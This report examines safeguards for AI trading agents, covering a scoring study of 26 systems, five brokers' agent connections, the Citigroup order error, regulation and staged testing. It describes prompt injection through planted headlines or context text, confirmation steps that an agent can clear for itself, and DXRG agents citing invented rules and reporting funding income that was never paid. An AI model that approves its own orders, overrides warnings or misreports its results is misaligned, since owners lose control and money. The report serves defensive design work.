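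The scoring covers 18 safeguards. Seven, such as computing the largest possible loss before entering a trade, guard against mistakes by an honest agent. The other 11, such as checking where a news item came from, guard against manipulation. A system gets full marks for a safeguard only if something outside the model enforces it. It gets partial marks if the safeguard depends on the model following an instruction, is optional, or can be cleared by the agent.

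| Group | Systems | Can place orders | No mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, 20 stars or more | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, smaller | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

If an agent can sell call options without owning the shares, the potential loss is unlimited, because the seller may have to deliver the shares at a fixed price however much they cost to buy. The broker interfaces of OKX, Public and Webull allow such sales with no confirmation and no limit outside the model, so a single tool call can expose the account to that loss.

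These results describe the worst case, because the study assumes the most permissive settings and the highest options approval that a broker gives its customers. A customer without that approval could not place the order. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing money.

The figure of 10 in 22 also needs care because it counts mandatory human approval as a limit. It includes Interactive Brokers and TradeStation on that basis, although their customers can approve the sale of an uncovered call. Four of the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss have a "limit outside the model", and three of those four require a person to approve each order. A cap on the number of contracts would not bound the loss either, because selling even one uncovered call has no maximum loss.

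None of the 26 systems fully enforces a check on its text sources or compares market data with an independent feed. Eight include an instruction for the model to be careful about sources. An attacker who writes into the model's context can try to override that instruction, and any resulting order within the size limit goes through.

The best-protected systems had few users. Two open-source projects enforced eight safeguards each, more than any others, but one had no stars and the other had three. No broker interface enforced more than three safeguards.

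The study scores documented designs at one point in time, so it may miss safeguards that a broker uses but does not describe. One person scored the first 13 systems, and a language model helped score the other 13 and recheck parts of the result. No second person independently scored the systems. It is easy to check published code for a confirmation step in an order tool, so the counts of unattended systems are fairly reliable. Distinguishing full from partial protection takes more judgement, so the count of 10 in 22 could change by a few systems.

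### Five brokers compared

The table compares five firms' agent connections. The entries for Alpaca and Interactive Brokers rely on Wang and Saxena, who read both firms' documentation. The other entries come mainly from the firms themselves.

| Firm | What the agent can reach | Who confirms an order | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Trades in one account, reads all of them | The customer by default with Robinhood's own agents, but can switch this off | Spending limits, no uncovered options |
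| tastytrade | The connected account | The agent itself | Sanity checks and rate limits, uncovered options if the account allows them |
| Alpaca | The connected account | Nobody | No uncovered options |
| Interactive Brokers | Drafts orders only | The customer, always | Uncovered calls possible at the highest approval level |
| Kraken | The tools and permissions the owner chooses | The customer, or the model in some applications | Size limits and permitted pairs on the key |

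Robinhood's approval settings depend on the kind of agent. Robinhood says approvals are on by default, but Roberts reported that users could opt for them. Finder reported that approvals for outside agents connected through MCP had not yet reached all customers. A customer can check the setting with a small order before relying on it.

Robinhood's documents also differ on which options an agent can trade. Wang and Saxena found that a support article mentioned only buying options, while the order tool's description included covered calls, puts backed by cash, and spreads. The loss on a put backed by cash is limited but can be large, because the account must buy 100 shares at the agreed price even if the share price collapses.

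No firm in the table is safest in every respect. Interactive Brokers has the strictest approval rules but allows the most dangerous option sales. Alpaca protects better against the largest losses because it refuses those sales whatever the agent writes, although it requires no approval.

### Confirmations the agent can give itself

According to tastytrade, an agent can place an order there only with the token from its dry run, and the token expires after 60 seconds. In its announcement, the company describes this to customers as "a separate confirmation" before any order, but the agent can request and use the token without a person seeing either step.

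The token check compares two calls from the same agent, so it catches a quantity that changes between the dry run and the order. It misses errors made before the dry run. If the model misreads 0.05 BTC as 0.5, it writes 0.5 in both calls and the token matches. The token also matches if a planted headline persuades the agent to sell, because the agent submits the same sale in the dry run and the order.

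Kraken's server normally asks the customer to approve every order and withdrawal. Some AI applications cannot display this request. In those applications, according to Kraken, the call runs if the model sets a field called "acknowledged" to true. This is weaker than tastytrade's token because the model only has to fill in one more field. Kraken advises customers using these applications to rely on the application's own approval prompt, but customers who have turned that prompt off have no approval step left.

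Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates a share order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. The agent reads the warnings and decides whether to continue. The warnings may help a careful model correct a mistake, but they do not restrict a model that ignores them.

Wang and Saxena recommend sending the confirmation through a channel that the agent does not control, tying it to the exact order, and showing the broker's calculation of the largest possible loss. A notification on the owner's phone would meet the first condition if the agent had no access to the phone. Settings that remove the confirmation also need protection. One open-source server for Charles Schwab accounts asks for approval through the chat service Discord, but a start-up option named "jesus-take-the-wheel" turns off the approval step.

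### What a person approving an order sees

An approver sees the order and usually the model's reasons for it, but not a hidden instruction in a web page the model read or a false number in a tool's reply. They can judge whether the order looks sensible, but they may be relying on the same false information.

An options order is harder to check than a bitcoin purchase. The order ticket might include an implied volatility (the size of future price moves that an option's price implies), which nobody can verify from a price chart. If the agent has left out the protective half of a spread, the ticket still looks like an ordinary sale that brings in money, so the approver has to notice that the other half is missing.

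Repetition makes this worse. Suppose the example agent proposes ten orders a day and one in 1,000 has the wrong quantity. The owner reads 3,650 tickets a year, about four of them wrong. Someone who has approved hundreds of correct orders in a row is likely to only glance at the next one, and "buy 0.5 BTC" looks much like "buy 0.05 BTC".

The approval screen can show figures that make the error obvious. Code would calculate them from the order and the account, without using the model's text:

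- notional: $30,005, ten times the usual purchase
- position afterwards: 0.50 BTC, five times the owner's limit
- leverage afterwards: 3.0
- loss if bitcoin falls by 2%: about $600.

The execution layer should refuse any order too large for the account's limits before the owner is asked to approve it. Approval is more useful for orders within the limits that are unusual in some way, such as the first trade in a new instrument. The owner is more likely to read these requests properly if there are a few each week than if every order needs approval.

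Approval also takes time. If the owner answers after ten minutes, the quote is out of date and a stop order may have closed the position. The layer has to repeat all its checks after approval, and it should treat silence as a refusal. Exits within the limits should not wait for approval, since the owner may be asleep when the price falls.

### Warnings and hard blocks at Citigroup

A warning may do little to stop a mistaken order, as an error at Citigroup's London business showed on 2 May 2022. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both fined the firm.

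The trader checked the value in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on.

The system then displayed 711 messages in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) distinguishes hard blocks, which an individual trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which the trader can. Of these messages, 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with a single click, without scrolling down. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

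| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on single orders | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

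The algorithm spread its orders over the day, which gave the trader time to notice. About 13 minutes after entering the basket, the trader saw an unexpected position in another system and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10. The cancellation could not reverse the $1.4 billion of sales already made. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

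The hard blocks worked on every order they covered, but none covered the total value of the basket. The firm's New York desk had had a hard block on total basket value since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have cancelled the whole basket.

A soft warning for the total value was set at $100 million. Because the price feed was missing, the warning showed only that the value could not be found. An execution layer should refuse the order when such a calculation fails.

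Human monitoring did not stop the orders either. The team that normally watched the desk's orders was on leave, and its replacement did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

Limits can also be too loose to help. Citigroup's limit on a single order was $2 billion, while the intended basket of 349 stocks averaged about $166,000 per order. Citigroup had also widened a limit on price moves from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. After the error, it cut the single-order limit to $250 million and blocked baskets above $4 billion. A $2.9 billion basket, 50 times the intended size, would still pass the new basket limit. A trading desk needs room for orders of very different sizes, but the example account usually buys $3,000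 at a time, so it can use a much tighter limit of $4,000.

An agent can override a soft warning as easily as the trader did, because the warning is just more text in its context. Limits that the owner never wants exceeded should be hard blocks. Changing one should require a separate step that the agent cannot take, preferably when no order is waiting.

### What the law requires, and of whom

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that have access to a securities market or give customers access to one. These brokers must themselves control the order checks the rule requires. The rule does not require customers to set any limits, and it generally does not cover bitcoin perpetuals, because they are not securities. Wang and Saxena argue that brokers should apply similar filters where agents connect, with price collars and limits on order frequency.

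FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, requires brokers to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading. Under its Rule 2360, the broker considers the customer's experience and finances, but learns nothing from them about the software that will place the orders. In 2021, FINRA found that Robinhood had used "option account approval bots" with little supervision by staff. Wang and Saxena propose a separate approval level for agents that excludes uncovered selling, which would remove the unbounded losses at six of the eight broker interfaces they scored.

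In its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warned member firms that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. It suggested that firms track and restrict agents' actions. The guidance covers firms' own use of agents and creates no new duties.

The EU's main rules on algorithmic trading are in a regulation known as RTS 6. It requires investment firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders, monitor trading as it happens, and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. This stop switch does not close existing positions. The UK has similar rules, and its regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, partly for breaking them.

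The FCA quotes the EU definition of algorithmic trading, in which a computer algorithm decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. An agent that trades unattended fits this definition. But an individual who trades their own money through an ordinary broker is generally not an investment firm, so RTS 6 does not require them to install a limit or a stop switch.

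Roberts reported that it was unclear who would be liable if an agent caused a loss, and that Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice. Like Robinhood, tastytrade makes customers responsible for every order from their account, including orders from unattended automated systems.

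## Testnets, paper trading and the first live orders

The customer usually pays for an agent's mistakes, so it is worth finding as many as possible before the agent trades at full size. Five kinds of trial can help. In a replay, the program gives the model recorded situations and saves the orders it proposes. On a testnet, the agent sends orders to a separate copy of an exchange, where the money is worthless. In paper trading, a simulator fills the agent's orders at live prices, but no order reaches the market. In a shadow run, the program reads live prices and the live account and computes each order without sending it. In the last kind of trial, the agent trades very small amounts of real money.

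| Trial | Faults it can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Invented rules, wrong quantities, answers that change between repeats | Lost replies, bad fills, the effect of one trade on the next |
| Testnet | Wrong signatures, refused fields, mishandled fills and restarts | Slippage, unprofitable decisions |
| Paper trading | Overtrading, decisions that contradict each other over days | Slippage, queueing, refusals by the exchange |
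| Shadow run | Wrong readings of the live account, orders outside the limits | Anything that happens after an order leaves |
| Small live orders | Real fees, fills and refusals | Slippage at full size, rare events |

Replays are inexpensive and repeatable, so a developer can run the same situations before and after changing a prompt. But the model's choices don't change the recorded situations that follow, so a replay cannot show where a series of decisions leads. Barton and colleagues use replays to study how models behave, but do not accept them as evidence of profit.

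A shadow run has a similar problem. Suppose the example agent decides at noon to buy 0.05 BTC. The program does not send the order, so at 12:15 the account still holds no BTC, and the model may decide to buy again. Ninety-six proposed purchases in a day would therefore not show that the agent buys too often. The owner should judge each order separately by its side, size and price. Kraken's *Your agent can trade now* describes an option that simulates a live order without placing it.

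### What testnets leave out

A testnet is the best place to test the code that sends orders and reads replies. According to Binance's *Testnet General Info*, its spot testnet generally has the same rate limits and the same rules on order price and quantity as the live exchange, so an order that breaks one of those rules should fail on both.

Testnets do not fully replicate live exchanges. Binance's testnet supports only the main group of trading, account and market-data requests, and Binance notes that its features do not always match those of the live exchange. Hypercall, a trading venue on Hyperliquid's network, does not enforce rate limits on its testnet. An agent that resends a refused order every second could run there for days, then exceed the limit on a live exchange within minutes.

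Testnet prices and fills are also unreliable, so profits and losses there are not evidence about a strategy. Nobody earns money by quoting good prices on a testnet, and the order book may be almost empty as a result. An order that would cost $3,000.50 in total on the live market might fill at 65,900 per BTC on the testnet, and a single odd trade could trigger a stop.

Binance deletes all orders on its testnet about once a month, without notice. After a reset, the execution layer's record no longer matches the account, though no trade caused the difference. The layer should then block purchases and alert the owner, so each reset tests whether reconciliation works.

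### What paper engines leave out

Paper trading can run for weeks at live prices, so it is useful for seeing the cumulative effect of an agent's decisions. Its weak point is the accuracy of its fills. Interactive Brokers' *I Received an Execution in my Paper Trader Account* explains that the broker has to simulate the exchange as well as the account, so paper fills cannot exactly match the real market.

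Order size is one source of error in paper trading. Alpaca's *Paper Trading* states that the simulator does not compare an order's quantity with the quantity available. If sellers offer only 0.03 BTC at 60,010, such a simulator could still fill a purchase of 0.05 BTC entirely at that price. It could also fill 5 BTC at that price, so an order 100 times too large would look harmless.

Resting orders cause a different error. Alpaca's simulator ignores queue position and fills a resting bid only when the lowest ask falls to the bid's price. In a real market, someone can sell to a bid at 60,000 while the lowest ask stays at 60,010. The simulator misses these fills and includes only those where the ask has fallen, so it exaggerates adverse selection. A simulator that filled the bid as soon as anyone traded at 60,000 would understate adverse selection, because other orders may be ahead in the queue.

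Coinrule's *Paper trading explained* describes an even simpler engine, which fills orders at the midpoint between bid and ask and charges no fees. If the example agent alternated between buying and selling 0.05 BTC on its 96 daily turns, the spread would cost $24 a day and a fee of 0.055% per order would cost about $158. A strategy that earned $100 a day on this engine would therefore lose about $82 a day in a real account.

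Paper accounts also avoid some exchange failures. Altrady, which sells crypto trading software, notes that some exchanges process requests more slowly in volatile periods, while its paper accounts keep their normal speed. A paper trial can therefore miss delays that occur just when an agent needs to exit.

Such simplifications affected the study of DXRG's fleet, in which most accounts were paper accounts. Barton and colleagues report that the engine filled orders at the market price without slippage and applied no funding payments to any of its 14,596 fills. If the example account held 0.10 BTC at $60,000 and paid 0.01% funding three times a day, it would pay about $54 in 30 days, or 0.54% of its balance. Some agents reported funding income that the engine had never paid. An owner should calculate results from the fills, not from the model's description of them.

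The engine also used a maintenance margin of 0.4% as a placeholder, and liquidated positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would have done. To see why this matters, take a $10,000 position backed by $2,000 of margin. With a maintenance margin of m, the exchange liquidates it once the price has fallen by

(0.2 − m) / (1 − m).

With the engine's 0.4% maintenance margin, the price must fall 19.7% to trigger liquidation, but with an illustrative 10% margin, a fall of 11.1% is enough. If the price falls 15% and then recovers, the paper position survives, but an exchange requiring the 10% margin would have closed a real one. Real margin rules would therefore probably have produced more than the fleet's 205 liquidations from the same trades.

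### Faults provoked on purpose

Some faults are too rare to find by waiting for them. If 0.5% of orders time out and the execution layer mishandles 1% of those timeouts, one order in 20,000 goes wrong. At 96 orders a day, that is about one every 208 days. A developer can instead cause 300 timeouts in an afternoon by connecting the execution layer to a simulated exchange that can delay, drop or change its replies.

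| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped reply | Fill an order for 0.05 BTC and discard the reply | The layer finds the order by its identifier and buys nothing more |
| Partial fill | Fill 0.03 of 0.05 BTC and cancel the rest | The record shows 0.03, the stop covers 0.03, and the other 0.02 needs a new decision |
| Duplicate call | Submit a proposal twice at once, then again at 60,012 in the same turn | The exchange receives one order, and the other calls return its status |
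| Stale quote | Freeze the price feed for two minutes | The layer refuses purchases but allows reduce-only exits |
| Restart during an order | Stop the program before sending, after sending, and after the reply | Each decision leads to at most one order, and any position has a stop |
| Tripped loss limit | Report equity of $9,590 after a peak of $10,000 | The layer refuses purchases, alerts the owner and allows exits, even after a restart |

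A faulty program can pass some of these tests for the wrong reason. A program that never resends orders passes the dropped-reply test but buys nothing if the request itself is lost. The developer should also discard some requests before they reach the exchange and check that the retry places exactly one order. A layer that refuses every purchase passes the loss-limit test, so the developer should also check that the layer accepts a normal purchase when equity is $9,610, which is 3.9% below the peak.

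The set should also include two faults from DXRG's records. In one of its replay comparisons, 14.9% of tool calls returned an error message inside a normal reply, so the connection reported success even though the call had failed. The stand-in exchange should send such replies, and the layer should read the error and record no fill. The exchange should also fill an entry and then refuse its stop, which is the fault that left 24 of DXRG's 35 new positions unprotected. The layer should then close the position within seconds.

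Some simulators produce faults by themselves. Alpaca's simulator fills only a random part of an order 10% of the time. If these partial fills are independent, 29 orders give a 95% chance of at least one. That many orders would probably catch a program that always ignores partial fills, but not one that fails only when a second fault happens at the same moment.

### Mixing up test and live accounts

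A program that can switch easily from test to live trading can also switch by mistake. In Kraken's command-line program, the commands for a paper order and a live order differ by one word. The default order type is market in paper trading but limit in live trading, so a live command that omits the type does not place the order the owner tested. Kraken's paper trading needs no credentials, so the owner can keep them off the test machine, where a live order entered by mistake would then produce an error instead of a trade.

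Kraken's program also looks for credentials in several places, and a key in the computer's environment variables takes precedence over a stored one. An owner might create a new key without withdrawal rights but keep trading with an older, more powerful key left in those variables.

On Hyperliquid, the same request works on the live network and the testnet, and only the URL differs. All the examples in Hyperliquid's *API* use the live URL, so a developer who copies one without changing it contacts the real exchange. According to Hyperliquid's *Testnet faucet*, users can get test money only if they have deposited real money from the same wallet address. Many testers therefore have a funded live account, possibly controlled by the same private key. Users who log in by email get a different wallet address on each network, so a program that queries the live one on the testnet may find no position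 and keep buying.

The reverse mix-up can be just as expensive. If a program buys on the live exchange but sends the stop-loss to the testnet, it receives a confirmation even though the real position is unprotected.

Alpaca gives each paper account its own key and web address, so a program normally trades live by accident only if both settings are wrong. Other designs can copy this by having one setting select the key, the web address and the account together. At startup, the execution layer should read the account's number and balance from the exchange, and stop if either is not as expected.

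### How much a clean run proves

Suppose each order fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n orders all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

| Clean orders | Failure rate still possible | Time at 96 orders a day | Failures possible in 30 days |
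|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 3% | 1 day | 90 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 days | 29 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 31 days | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 months | 0.3 |

After 300 clean orders, the agent could still make about one faulty order a day. Showing that at most about one order in a thousand is faulty takes 3,000 clean orders, which is about 31 days of trading, or longer for an agent that trades less. The example agent is limited to six purchases a day, each followed by a sale, so it sends at most 12 orders a day and would need at least 250 days. This is another reason to provoke faults. If the layer handles 300 provoked timeouts correctly, that shows it mishandles at most about 1% of timeouts, without months of waiting.

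The rule also assumes that orders are independent, but orders from one market regime rarely are. Suppose a fault affects 20% of orders on very volatile days and none on other days, and one day in 30 is very volatile. The average failure rate is 0.67%, but the chance that 31 days include no very volatile day is (29/30)^31, or about 35%. The agent would then complete almost 3,000 clean orders, and the rule would put its failure rate below about 0.1%. Volatile days also tend to cluster, which makes a quiet month more likely than this calculation suggests.

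Barton and colleagues measured how much this dependence matters for trading results and found that intervals based on individual positions instead of days were about 2.5 times too narrow. That is equivalent to overstating the number of independent positions about sixfold. If order failures were similarly dependent, 3,000 clean orders would count as about 480, and the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. This is only a rough guide, since the measurement concerned returns and not failures. Counting days is stricter, since after 31 clean days, faults could still occur on up to about 9% of days.

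Profit in a short trial is even less reliable. In DXRG's tests, shifting the schedule by 15 minutes, with the set-up otherwise unchanged, turned an $88 loss into a $21 gain in one case and a $9 gain into a $75 loss in another.

### DX Terminal Pro's tests before launch

Before DX Terminal Pro's agents traded real ETH, DXRG revised their prompt 24 times in about three weeks. Barton and colleagues replayed 3,000 recorded situations with different prompts, keeping the market, portfolio, strategy and settings the same. They also ran groups of about 2,000 agents through many turns in a test environment. A language model then sorted 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning by stated motive.

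| Fault | Before | After | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales that cited invented rules | 57% | 3% | Told agents that past decisions were not precedents |
| Decisions not to trade that focused on fees | 32.5% | under 10% | Compared fees with typical price moves |
| Share of capital put to use in one affected group | 42.9% | 78.0% | Explained a token's payout before its price crash |

Another fault made agents at the highest activity setting trade less often than those at the middle setting, on 8.3% of turns compared with 10.7%. DXRG had told agents what percentage of the time to stay out of the market at each level. Replacing the percentages with comparative wording restored the intended order.

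Small edits to the prompt had large effects. When DXRG moved one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of reasoning samples that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. A clean run with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the next version will behave, even if the change looks minor.

The tests are good evidence that developers can find and reduce specific faults before launch, but they did not remove the faults. Barton and colleagues report that agents in live trading cited invented reasons in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later, and in 41–54% of the turns in which they chose not to trade. The 3% measured before launch covered only sales, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. DXRG kept the prompt unchanged during the event, so a better prompt does not explain the fall from 13.3% to 6.1%.

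Agents trading real ETH also herded into the same tokens, as they had in an earlier simulation with play money. In the largest wave of selling, agents made 438 sales of one token, a median of 9.5 seconds apart. A replay of separate situations cannot reproduce this herding, because the prices recorded for one agent do not respond to the other agents' trades. At the end of the event, 16.2% of the vaults were in profit.

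### A staged release

Kraken's guide for agents, copied in Cursor Directory's *Kraken CLI*, recommends at least a week of paper trading, then at least a week of live trading in which a person approves each order, before the agent trades alone. The sequence is sensible, but a week is short. Even at 96 orders a day, a week without failures covers only 672 orders, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.45%. At 12 orders a day, it could be about 3.5%.

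The schedule below gives illustrative thresholds for the example account. The owner should decide on thresholds before the trial, since it is tempting to relax one the agent has just missed.

| Stage | Usual order | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | None sent | 3,000 situations, 500 of them from volatile days; fewer than 1% wrong quantities; no order outside the limits passes the layer |
| Testnet and stand-in exchange | 0.05 BTC, worthless money | 300 clean repeats of each provoked fault |
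| Paper trading beside a shadow run | 0.05 BTC, simulated | 31 days, at least 3 with a price move of 5%; no unexplained difference between records |
| Live, with approval | 0.001 BTC | 100 orders; a stop within 5 seconds of every entry; average price within 0.02% of the paper fill |
| Live, unattended | 0.001 BTC | 300 orders; no unexplained position; loss below 4% |
| Live, unattended | 0.01 BTC | 300 orders; the same conditions |
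| Full size | 0.05 BTC | The owner's normal limits continue |

The owner has to lower the limits along with the order size. For orders of 0.001 BTC, one fiftieth of the usual purchase, the account should hold $200, with an order limit of $80 and a position limit of 0.002 BTC. If the owner left the $4,000 order limit unchanged, an order for 0.05 BTC would pass even though it is 50 times the intended size.

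Small orders also don't show the slippage that larger orders would have, because the quantity at the best ask usually covers them. The step to 0.01 BTC helps, but the owner should compare live fill prices with the paper fills again at full size.

At 12 orders a day, the 700 live orders placed before the agent trades at full size take about 58 days. With 31 days of paper trading, the whole release takes about three months, and an early profit is not a reason to shorten it.

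If the agent places an order outside its limits, or holds a position that does not match its records or has no stop, it should go back to the provoked-fault tests and restart its count at zero. If its model or prompt changes, it should go back to replay. The provoked-fault results still apply as long as the execution layer's code has not changed.
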